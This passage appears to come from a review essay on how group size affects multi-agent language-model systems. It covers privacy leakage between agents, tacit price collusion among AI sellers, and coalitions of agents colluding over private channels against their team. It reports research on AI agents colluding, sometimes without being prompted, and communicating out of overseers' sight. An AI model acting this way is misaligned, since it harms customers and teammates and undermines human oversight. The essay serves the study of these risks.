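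The other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, leaked between 1 and 8 per cent. At such low rates, the ranking of topologies is unreliable. With GPT-4o-mini and six agents, for instance, the tree leaked more than the complete graph (5.25 against 4.27 per cent), but the difference is about one item out of 104. The choice of model affected leakage far more than the number of agents did. In a complete graph of four agents, Llama leaked more than six times as much as GPT-4o.

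The complete graph can also be used to check how noisy these figures are. Every agent is one step from every other, so it shouldn't matter which two are the target and the attacker. Liu and colleagues report results for three such pairs with six agents. DeepSeek leaked 14.74, 22.76 and 18.59 per cent, a spread of 8 points, while its leakage rose only 2.2 points from four agents to six. Llama's spread was 5.1 points, and its leakage fell 4.3 points from four agents to six. So neither change is good evidence that the number of agents affects leakage on the complete graph.

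### Distance and rounds

The fall on the chain is easier to explain, because less information leaked when the attacker was farther from the target. With Llama as the model and the target at one end of a six-agent chain, the leakage rate was 21.80 per cent when the attacker was next to the target and 1.28 per cent when it was at the other end. The table averages the results for all the positions that Liu and colleagues tested at each distance.

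| Steps from target to attacker | Chain of 4 | Chain of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 4 | | 2.9% |
| 5 | | 1.3% |

The leak rate roughly halves with each extra step, and it is about the same in both chains at a given distance. The longer chain has a lower average mainly because more of its pairs are far apart. Even if its rates at one to three steps had matched those in the chain of four, the average would have dropped from 19.2 to about 14.2 per cent, about four-fifths of the actual fall.

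The same happens in the ring. With six agents instead of four, its average leakage rate fell from 24.36 to 16.99 per cent, but the rate between neighbours hardly changed (30.13 per cent with four agents, 29.49 with six).

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups leak less because the agents check one another. Mutual checking could explain part of the small drop in leakage between neighbours on the chain, but most of the overall decline can be explained without it. If the payroll agent holds an employee's file and the agent next to it is trying to get the file, a longer chain does little to protect the employee.

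Dates, times and places leaked most, names leaked little, and regulated identifiers such as credit card numbers almost never leaked. This ranking was the same at all three sizes, so an average rate of 25 per cent combines a higher rate for dates, times and places with a rate near zero for card numbers.

Leakage rose steeply in the first two or three rounds and levelled off after the third or fourth. Liu and colleagues explain that the early rounds spread whatever the target reveals, while the later ones mostly repeat it. On a long chain, nothing the target writes can reach an attacker five steps away before the fifth round, but the average curve still flattens earlier because so little information gets that far. Similarly, in *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark that tests single agents without any inter-agent messages, the number of steps an agent took had only a weak effect on how much it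 leaked.

### A falling rate and a rising total

MAMA always has one agent that holds a secret and one that tries to get it. The agents that Liu and colleagues add can relay an item of the secret, but it doesn't count as a leak if they read it themselves. In the office, by contrast, each agent has its own files, so a new agent brings more secrets that could leak and could also receive those of others.

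The table below shows how much this matters, using the rates for Llama-3.1-70B. One unit of leakage is one agent's whole private file reaching one other agent. Only the first row comes from the experiment. The other two are calculations that assume every pair of holder and seeker would leak at the average rate Liu and colleagues measured for a single pair. They did not test this assumption.

| Who holds and who seeks | Complete graph, n = 4 | n = 6 | Exponent | Chain, n = 4 | n = 6 | Exponent |
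|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holds, one seeks | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −1.0 |
| One holds, all others seek | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| All hold, all seek | 3.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

In the last row, four agents form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, counting A's secret reaching B separately from B's reaching A. On the complete graph, total leakage is 12 × 0.2965, or about 3.6. Six agents form 30 ordered pairs, so total leakage is 30 × 0.2532, or about 7.6. Total leakage more than doubles when the number of agents rises by half, even though the rate per pair falls.

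The same measurements give a growth exponent below zero, just under 1 or near 2, depending on which agents hold secrets and which seek them. Between four agents and six, the rate per pair fell by 15 per cent on the complete graph and by 32 per cent on the chain. It would have had to fall by more than 40 per cent for the total in the last row to grow more slowly than the number of agents.

These exponents are rough. Replacing the six-agent rate on the complete graph with the lowest or highest of the three equivalent placements changes the exponent from 1.9 to 1.6 or 2.1. With DeepSeek's rates, the exponents in the last row would be 2.6 for the complete graph and 2.2 for the chain. Both exceed 2 partly because the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n² when n is this small.

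The curves also can't safely be extended far beyond six agents. On a very long chain, if the rate kept halving with each step, nearly all of an agent's leakage would go to the few agents closest to it. Adding agents at the far end would barely change how much it leaked, so the exponent would fall towards 1. On a complete graph, every agent is directly connected to every other, so the exponent would stay near 2 as long as the rate per pair did not fall.

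It is hard to guess whether this would hold when every agent is asking. An agent with five colleagues asking for its file might become warier, or it might have less room in a 100-word note for each item it picks up. It might also see others disclose information and do the same.

### Negotiations, pipelines and simulated populations

Some evidence supports that last possibility. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social platform for thousands of AI agents and found that an agent was eight times as likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. Explicit privacy instructions reduced leakage, but rates stayed above 37.8 per cent. If disclosure spreads this way, a larger group might leak at a higher rate because it is more likely to contain an agent that discloses first.

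Priyanshu and colleagues did not vary the number of agents, though, so they can't say whether a thousand agents leak at a higher rate than a hundred. They report that OpenAI's models committed privacy violations in 45.30 per cent of cases on their platform, against 19.95 per cent in CIMemories, an existing test that uses single exchanges. But the two tests differ in tasks, conversation length and number of agents, so the gap doesn't show an effect of size either.

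*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) used groups of different sizes, in 200 negotiations with three to seven agents each. Every agent had private information that bore on the deal. In one negotiation, for example, a power company's grid can't yet handle the project under discussion. When the agents had to judge for themselves what was private, GPT-5 leaked 35.1 per cent of the private items and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0 per cent. When their instructions listed the items to protect, the rates were 25.0 and 50.7 per cent. Most of the leaks were partial, such as hints.

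Juneja and colleagues don't report leakage separately for three, four or seven agents. Even if they did, the comparison would be difficult, because they drew the number of agents at random for each scenario and each scenario has its own story and secrets. The negotiations also give agents an unusually strong reason to reveal private information. *PiSAs* (2026), which compares several benchmarks of this kind, points out that every MAGPIE scenario is designed to have a solution once the private items are known, so an agent that withholds them is supposed to make a deal harder. Juneja and colleagues found that higher leakage did tend to go with better task scores.

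*AgentSocialBench* (2026) covers exchanges between two agents and among larger groups, with each agent serving a different person. Its most surprising result is that teaching agents how to describe sensitive facts in vaguer terms led them to talk about those facts more.

Besides MAMA, *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents most directly. It tests pipelines of two, three, four and five agents, where each agent passes its work to the next, to study how leakage changes with pipeline length. One of its measures is mutual information, which captures how much an agent's output reveals about its private data even when no complete item appears. As in the MAMA chain, each added agent also lengthens the path, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of distance. Doing so would require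 adding agents while keeping the distance between the holder and the seeker constant.

### Adding up privacy losses

Mathematicians have a precise account of how small disclosures accumulate, though it comes from the publication of statistics rather than from conversation. Differential privacy limits how much a release can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

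P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε is the privacy loss. If it is 0.1, adding or removing someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent, so nobody can learn much about that person from the result. If ε is 10, the probability can rise by a factor of up to about 22,000, which guarantees very little privacy. Statisticians usually keep ε small by adding random noise to the result.

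Composition theorems give the loss from several releases together. If two releases use independent noise and have losses ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of any pair of results can change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The losses simply add, so k releases with a loss of ε each cost at most kε. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total for large k in exchange for a small probability δ that the guarantee fails:

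ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The table uses a loss of 0.1 per release and a δ of one in a million.

| Releases | Simple sum | Advanced bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

Both bounds are valid, so one can use the smaller one. Both depend on how many releases draw on a person's data. If each of n agents publishes one noisy figure about the same employee, the simple sum grows in proportion to n. If each agent computes a fresh figure about that employee for every other agent, there are n(n − 1) releases and the simple sum grows roughly as n². In that case the advanced bound grows more slowly, close to proportionally with n while ε is very small. Relaying a published figure adds nothing to the privacy loss, because the guarantee covers anything a reader could do with the published results.

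This would be an ideal defence against the kind of inference that exposed John, because the losses from separate answers can be added up. Three answers with a loss of 0.1 each could together reveal no more about him than a loss of 0.3 allows, whatever the questioner already knew. An agent's own judgement that its answer is harmless gives no such limit, since three answers that were harmless separately became harmful when combined.

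The theorems don't directly bound what agents reveal in ordinary conversation. Composition still works when each release depends on the earlier ones, but it requires an ε for every release, and a free-text message doesn't come with one. If the payroll agent writes that Anna earns 4,000 a month, that sentence is far more likely when her file says so than when she has no file, so no useful ε covers it. Adding noise to a sentence is harder than adding it to a total. The definition also requires specifying what counts as one person's record, but facts about Anna may be scattered across the payroll, travel and supplies agents' files and everyone's notes.

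Patil and colleagues observe that existing guarantees of this kind mostly cover a single model. El Yagoubi and colleagues propose applying differential privacy to messages between agents, but list the choice of a privacy budget, composition and the loss of performance as open problems. Noise would also make some messages unusable. For example, the agent that pays Anna needs her exact salary, so the firm has to control which agents receive the figure.

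## Is price collusion easier or harder with more sellers?

Economists expect collusion to become harder as a market grows, because a high price lasts only if every seller keeps to it, and each new seller could undercut the others. Experiments with AI sellers partly support this. In the most direct test with language models, prices peaked with three sellers and then fell, and groups of five never settled on a common price. The choice of model had at least as large an effect as the number of sellers. Many sellers that share one model or one pricing service may also behave like a much smaller group.

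### When undercutting pays

Suppose n sellers offer the same product and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all of them charge the price a single owner would choose, together they earn a monopoly profit of Π each period, which they split equally. They have no agreement, but each expects that if anyone undercuts, all the others will cut their prices to cost and keep them there, so nobody makes a profit again.

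Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. (It is higher when sellers can change prices more often, because the next period then comes sooner.) A seller that keeps to the high price earns Π/n now, an amount worth δΠ/n next period, and so on:

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ)).

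A seller that undercuts by a cent takes almost the whole Π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and a hundred need 0.99. The threshold rises because a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole market however many sellers there are, while a seller who keeps to the agreed price gets a smaller share with each one added. At a discount factor of 0.95, up to twenty sellers can sustain collusion.

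The condition shows when collusion can last, but not that it will start. If every seller expects the others to price at cost, none can gain by raising its price alone, so low prices are just as stable. Sellers that can't talk to one another still have to coordinate on the high price.

### Noticing a price cut

The derivation assumes that everyone sees a price cut at once. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that secret price cuts threaten collusion and are harder to detect in larger groups. Suppose each seller has 100 customers, and one wins 50 more with secret discounts. With two sellers, the rival loses half its customers and can guess why. With eleven, each of the other ten loses five customers, which could be due to chance.

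In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues work out the effect of imperfect detection for two sellers. The same reasoning extends to n sellers that share a monopoly profit. Let ρ be the chance that the others detect a cut, and let V = Π/(n(1 − δ)) be the value of keeping to the high price. An undercutter earns Π now and, with probability 1 − ρ, gets away with it and goes on sharing the monopoly profit from the next period. Undercutting is then worth Π + δ(1 − ρ)V, and it doesn't pay if

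δ ≥ (n − 1) / (n − 1 + ρ).

When detection is certain, ρ is 1 and this condition is the same as the earlier one. With a discount factor of 0.95, collusion can last with up to twenty sellers if detection is certain, ten if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and four if it is 20 per cent. If detection also gets harder as sellers join, as Stigler thought, the limit is even lower.

In most experiments with AI sellers, this problem doesn't arise because the researchers show every seller all the recent prices. That is realistic for online shops, where anyone can read a competitor's prices, but not for industries where firms negotiate privately with each customer.

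### People and simple learning programs

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler studied human sellers in markets of two to five. The sellers chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. The researchers found some collusion with two sellers. With three, output was around the competitive level, where no seller can gain by changing only its own output. They found no collusion with four or five.

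Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) ran a similar comparison with Q-learning programs, which start with no information about the market, try out prices and keep a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. Two programs gained about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, three gained 64 per cent and four gained 56 per cent. Collusion weakened as sellers were added, as it did among people, but much more gradually.

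Keppo and colleagues point out that Q-learning is hard to test in larger markets because its table grows exponentially with the number of sellers. With 20 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table must cover 400 combinations of past prices for two sellers and 3.2 million for five. Language models don't need such a table and can start setting prices immediately from a list of past prices given as text.

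### From two language-model sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues ran markets of two, three, four and five sellers, all copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open reasoning model. They told each seller that its cost was $1 per unit and its discount factor was 0.95, and instructed it to maximise its long-run profit. In each round, a seller could see everyone's prices and its own sales and profit from up to 100 earlier rounds. It then set a price, explained its choice and wrote a plan for later rounds. The sellers could not exchange messages and did not know how demand depended on price.

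The researchers ran each market ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Published rise above the competitive price | Average rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | did not converge |

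The number of rounds to convergence includes the 100 stable rounds, so the stable period began after about 95 rounds with two sellers, 108 with three and 442 with four.

The published percentages understate collusion in the larger markets. They compare every price with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price itself falls as sellers join. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses the same demand formula and puts the competitive price at $1.33 with four sellers. In that formula, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

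e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where pᵢ is seller i's price, the sum runs over all the sellers, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. Solving the formula for each market size gives the following benchmarks.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint monopoly price | Actual rise above competitive | Share of the way to monopoly |
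|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% | 26% |

By this measure, four sellers raised their price by about as much as two did, and five still charged well above the competitive price. The figure for five is probably too low, because for runs that never converged, the paper reports the lowest price any seller charged in the last round. Prices never settled with five sellers, so Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that collusion failed to emerge is true in that sense, but customers still paid more than they would have in a competitive market.

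The convergence test is also stricter for larger groups. Suppose each seller independently had a 1 per cent chance of straying outside the 5 per cent band in any round. The chance that every seller stayed inside it for 100 rounds would be 13 per cent with two sellers but less than 1 per cent with five. This alone could explain some of the delay with four sellers and some of the failure with five, but it can't explain why prices fell.

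### The peak at three

Three sellers charged more than two did, which neither Stigler's argument nor the 1 − 1/n condition predicts. Little of the difference comes from the joint monopoly price, which rises slightly with each added seller in this market because each one adds a product that some customers prefer. If three sellers had come as close to the monopoly price as two did, they would have charged about $1.83. Chance differences between runs are also an unlikely explanation, because prices varied little across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of two cents.

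A more plausible explanation is that $2.00 is a round number. Sellers that can't communicate need a price that each is likely to pick on its own, and copies of a language model may pick round ones. In Lee's experiment, every seller that ran on Google's Gemini model opened at exactly $3.00, and every seller that ran on Anthropic's Claude opened at exactly $2.50. With the numbers in this demand formula, the joint monopoly price for three sellers happens to be $2.00, so sellers that merely settled on a round number would look like perfect monopolists.

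Changing the currency unit could test this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because language models may not treat all units alike. Multiplying by 3.2 would move the monopoly price for three sellers from $2.00 to $6.40. If the sellers then settled at $6.00 or $6.50, the peak at three would reflect a preference for round numbers more than an effect of market size.

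No single growth exponent describes these results, because the overcharge peaks with three sellers. The price was 33 cents above the competitive level with two sellers, 63 with three, 30 with four and 20 with five, so the exponent is 1.6 from two sellers to three but about −0.5 from two to five.

### Incentives or coordination?

With a discount factor of 0.95, the simple formula allows twenty sellers, so it gives no reason for five to fail. But it assumes that an undercutter takes the whole market and that punishment leaves everyone with nothing, and neither is true in this experiment. Keppo and colleagues give a more general condition for their two-seller model:

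δ ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit).

With five sellers and the demand formula above, each seller earns 0.169 per round at the joint monopoly price. A seller that undercuts the others as profitably as it can earns 0.343 in that round. If all five then return to the competitive price, each earns 0.062 per round. The condition is therefore δ ≥ 0.174/0.281, or about 0.62.

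| Sellers | Required discount factor, simple formula | Required discount factor, this market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Collusion is easier to sustain in this market than in the textbook one because a seller gains less by undercutting the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, about ninety sellers could sustain the monopoly price.

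The models may not have acted on the exact figure of 0.95, since it was only a number in their instructions. But they did respond to the discount factor, because two sellers given a discount factor of zero charged the competitive price. For impatience to explain why four sellers settled and five did not, the models would have had to behave as if their discount factor were between 0.56 and 0.62, which would be quite a coincidence. Impatient sellers could also have held a lower price, which requires a lower discount factor.

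That leaves coordination. In the three-seller markets, the sellers' written explanations were about matching the others at $2.00. With four sellers, they were about testing prices, and with five, mostly about the danger of being undercut. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sellers became less certain what the others would do. These explanations are only suggestive, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

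Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, though their main experiment has only two sellers. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. The price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup (the gap between the monopoly price and cost). A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The concern about price wars in the sellers' plans therefore helped keep prices up.

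The effect of this concern in a larger group is less clear. A seller with one rival can answer a price cut with its own, which punishes only the rival that cut first. A seller with four rivals can't punish one without also taking customers from the three that did nothing, and they may mistake the punishment for a new attack. This would make it harder for prices to settle, even if all five sellers wanted to avoid a price war. Researchers could test this by making one seller cut its price once in stable groups of different sizes and measuring how far the cut spreads.

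### Other models, other markets

If the number of sellers largely decided the outcome, four copies of one model should do about as well as four copies of another. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four providers, running 20 markets of 200 rounds for each model. The second column shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly the sellers gained, and the last shows how many of the 20 markets had settled by the end.

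| Model behind all four sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |

The Claude sellers usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds, whereas the four DeepSeek sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues took more than 400. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing.

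The instructions also differed between the two experiments. When Fish and colleagues changed a few lines of their instructions, one version brought two GPT-4 sellers close to monopoly profits, while a version that mentioned selling more by pricing lower led to clearly lower prices. It is therefore unsafe to compare a two-seller result from one study with a four-seller result from another. Keppo and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the number of sellers, but they did so with just one model. When they repeated part of their work with GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, they tested only pairs.

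Five sellers can also keep prices up in some markets, and they don't all need to take part if the ones that don't are small. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms of unequal size chose how much to produce. The four largest together had 95 per cent of the market. In all three runs, they produced less than the competitive amount, which raised the price for everyone. The smallest produced more than the competitive amount and profited from the higher price.

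Huang and colleagues ran a market closer to the textbook one, in which the seller with the lowest price made the whole sale. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if the price kept rising or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. Five runs each are too few to rank the instructions, and because the market always had three sellers, the experiment doesn't show whether adding sellers makes collusion easier or harder.

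Another of their experiments also used three agents, which competed for computing time. Each had a budget of $180 and a job with two stages, of six hours and four hours. The first 20 hours of computing time cost $30 each, and further hours cost $150 each. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue but could move one other agent to the front. When promoting another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other. They used up all the $30 hours and finished both stages, while the second agent could not afford even its first stage. An $80 fee for each promotion made the alliance temporary.

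The number of agents matters here because the capacity is fixed. Two agents need exactly 20 hours, so the cheap time would be enough for both, but it runs short with three. Despite its waste, the alliance completed two jobs, at the expense of the agent it excluded. If the agents had just taken turns, all three would have completed the first stage in 18 hours, but none could then have afforded the second, so they would have finished no jobs.

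### Unlike sellers

Most of these sellers were copies with the same instructions and information. Real competitors differ, and Keppo and colleagues found that some differences weaken collusion between two sellers. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 10% | 36% |
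| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | 7% | 42% |

An impatient seller has no reason to give up profit now for later rounds, and because every seller has to meet the condition, one impatient seller is enough to make it fail. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't detect and punish a cut, which is Stigler's problem. In one of the DeepSeek runs, the seller without price data stayed at $1.60 while the other moved to $1.55 to take some of its customers. GPT-5-mini followed the same pattern at much higher prices, and even its mismatched pairs charged more than the matched DeepSeek pair.

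When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level and never settled. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program kept changing its own. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, the smaller eventually followed the larger and prices rose by 21 per cent, though convergence took more than twice as long.

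Differences between sellers matter more in larger markets. Suppose each seller independently has a 10 per cent chance of being too impatient to collude. The chance that all of them are patient enough is 81 per cent with two sellers, 59 per cent with five and 12 per cent with twenty. Experiments that use only identical, patient sellers leave out this reason for collusion to fail in large groups.

But mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion in Lee's experiments. Markets with two or four different models gained 31 per cent of the extra monopoly profit on average, compared with 40 per cent for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 per cent, more than either model reached in single-model markets. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 73 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for DeepSeek alone. The Gemini sellers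 started with high prices and stopped cutting them early, and the other sellers settled just below them. The only mixed market clearly below the single-model average was the one with one seller of each model, which reached 2 per cent.

A single kind of seller could also keep a whole market from settling. Eleven of the 100 markets that included GPT-5 nano settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. A larger market is more likely to include such a seller, but the unsettled markets did not always have low prices.

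Field evidence also suggests that one competitor that sets prices differently can prevent collusion. Lee describes a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that in German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Many sellers, few decision-makers

The 1 − 1/n condition counts sellers that make their own decisions. If a hundred landlords let four pricing services set their rents, and each service sets the same rent for all its clients, no landlord can undercut the others alone. A service can, by lowering the rents of all 25 of its clients together. If m sellers always move together, they already receive m/n of the monopoly profit, so the condition becomes

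δ ≥ 1 − m/n.

When m is 25 and n is 100, the required discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.75, the same as for four independent sellers. A shared service also makes price cuts easier to detect, because it has all its clients' prices. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was aimed at the use of competitors' non-public data. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal price data as support for this approach.

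Sellers that share a model are less closely linked than sellers that share a service, because each copy of the model is still instructed to maximise its own firm's profit and may see different data. Copies may start out coordinated, as Lee's Gemini sellers did when they set identical opening prices. But four copies of GPT-5 nano never settled, and neither did five copies of the DeepSeek model. Sharing a model can therefore reduce the effective number of sellers, but it may not.

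In the textbook market, one independent seller can undo the effect of a shared service. If 99 of the 100 landlords use the same service and one sets its own rent, the independent landlord must still be patient enough to meet the hundred-seller condition of 0.99, because it could take every tenant by undercutting the others. In practice, a landlord with twenty flats can't house a city. Like the smallest of the five firms in the quantity-setting experiment, it might fill its flats at slightly lower rents while the others kept theirs high.

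## Do larger groups of agents form coalitions against others?

A price cartel can fail if one large seller stays out and undercuts it. A coalition inside a cooperating team meets less resistance because the other agents assume that everyone is working on the same task. Most of them don't need to join the coalition or even know about it, as long as it is large enough, or well enough placed, to change the joint result.

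There is little direct evidence on whether such coalitions become more common as teams grow. The most careful measurements come from an experiment that did not vary team size. On a simulated social platform, more colluders did more harm, up to a point, but those agents had instructions to collude. About 700 agents without such instructions joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but that was a single event with one group size. Size also works against a coalition, because each added member could give it away.

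### Two objectives at once

Suppose the five office agents share the job of keeping the firm's costs down, but the travel and supplies agents also want light workloads for themselves. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, represent a divided agent of this kind as one that maximises

(1 − λ) × the team's score + λ × the coalition's score.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. An agent counts only the team's points at 0 and only the coalition's at 1. If one division of the work earns 10 points for the team and 2 for the coalition, and another earns 8 for the team and 6 for the coalition, the pair prefers the second once λ is above one third.

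When some members of a team collude against its shared score, they harm the other members and whoever set the task. Sellers in a cartel share no such score, and each seeks its own profit from the start. The customers who pay for their collusion never expected the sellers' help.

### The share a coalition needs

Suppose the office chooses its suppliers by majority vote, and every agent outside the coalition votes for the cheapest one. To win, a coalition needs 3 votes out of 5, 26 out of 51 or 251 out of 501. It needs more members as the number of agents grows, but always just over half of the total.

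The next table shows the chance that enough agents are willing to join. In the middle columns, each agent decides independently. In the last column, all the agents are copies that make the same decision.

| Agents | Votes needed | Each 40% likely to join | Each 60% likely to join | Copies, 40% likely to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 32% | 68% | 40% |
| 51 | 26 | 7% | 93% | 40% |
| 501 | 251 | 0.0003% | 99.9997% | 40% |

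In a large group, the share of agents willing to join a coalition is almost always close to its average. If that average is below half, adding agents makes a winning coalition less likely, even though each added agent roughly doubles the number of possible coalitions. If it is above half, adding agents makes a winning coalition nearly certain. Group size doesn't change the likelihood of a winning coalition when the agents are copies that all decide alike.

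A coalition needs a smaller share of the votes if the other agents have no firm opinion. Suppose the others vote at random between two suppliers. Their votes mostly cancel, and the coalition only has to outweigh the imbalance left by chance, which grows with the square root of the number of agents. Among 101 agents, a bloc of 11 would win about 88 per cent of such votes. Among 10,001 agents, a bloc of about 115 would win equally often, so the share needed falls from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. A small coalition therefore has the best chance of winning in large groups where most members don't care about the outcome.

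### Measuring collusion in a team

Nakamura and colleagues tested teams of language-model agents on allocating software work, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents discussed their plans for several rounds before choosing. Each possible outcome had a team score, so the researchers could compare the result with what the team would normally achieve.

They call a coalition S "Δ-collusive" if

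F(x*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ.

F is the team's score and x* is the outcome when the team works normally. x_S stands for the coalition's choices and x_−S for everyone else's, which stay at a baseline. If the office's score falls from its normal 100 to 88 when only the travel and supplies agents change their choices, those two agents are collusive for any Δ up to 12.

A coalition can also favour itself without lowering the team's score much. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by changing its own choice while the other agents' choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If each outsider missed out on 5 points and each member on 2, the coalition advantage is 3.

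Both measures are based on what agents do. To assess what agents write, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its ratings matched the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual human's did. The two kinds of measure can give different results because agents may plan to collude and then fail to act on it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", or may favour each other without writing anything suspicious.

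### A private channel for two

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They told the pair to maximise its own joint score in the prompted version, but gave no hint to collude in the unprompted version. They tested 19 models and compared each team with a similar one that had no private channel.

| Change from a team without the channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
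|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32 per cent of the time. The average advantage across models rose by 0.31 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect on what the agents did could be zero. The channel did reliably change what they wrote, as the average message rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

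GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 paired runs, the channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, which makes a chance result more likely.

Even the change in the messages is hard to interpret. In one published example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. A good colleague would write much the same on the public channel. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

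### Position and numbers

In the hospital task, the damage depended on which agents were in the coalition as well as on its instructions. One agent controlled the shared supplies, and the others each ran a department. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions to harm the hospitals' joint result even at their own expense. Teams normally lost between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions that included the supplies agent raised the loss to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of department agents only raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but the loss was only 0.07 with another model, Kimi-K2.

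In the voting example, every agent had equal power, so a coalition had to grow with the team. If a hospital system doubles its departments but keeps one supplies agent, a coalition that includes this agent may not have to grow. The coalition's share of the team would halve, but its power over the shared supplies would stay the same.

Nakamura and colleagues do not report testing different team sizes. In one of their software experiments, two of the team's six agents formed the coalition. They did vary the number of adversaries in the meeting task, across a complete graph, a chain, a star and three kinds of random network. In most of these networks, the other agents' belief in a false claim about a colleague rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries repeating it. The team's score changed less. When each adversary made a false claim about a different colleague, the score fell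 further but the claims spread less.

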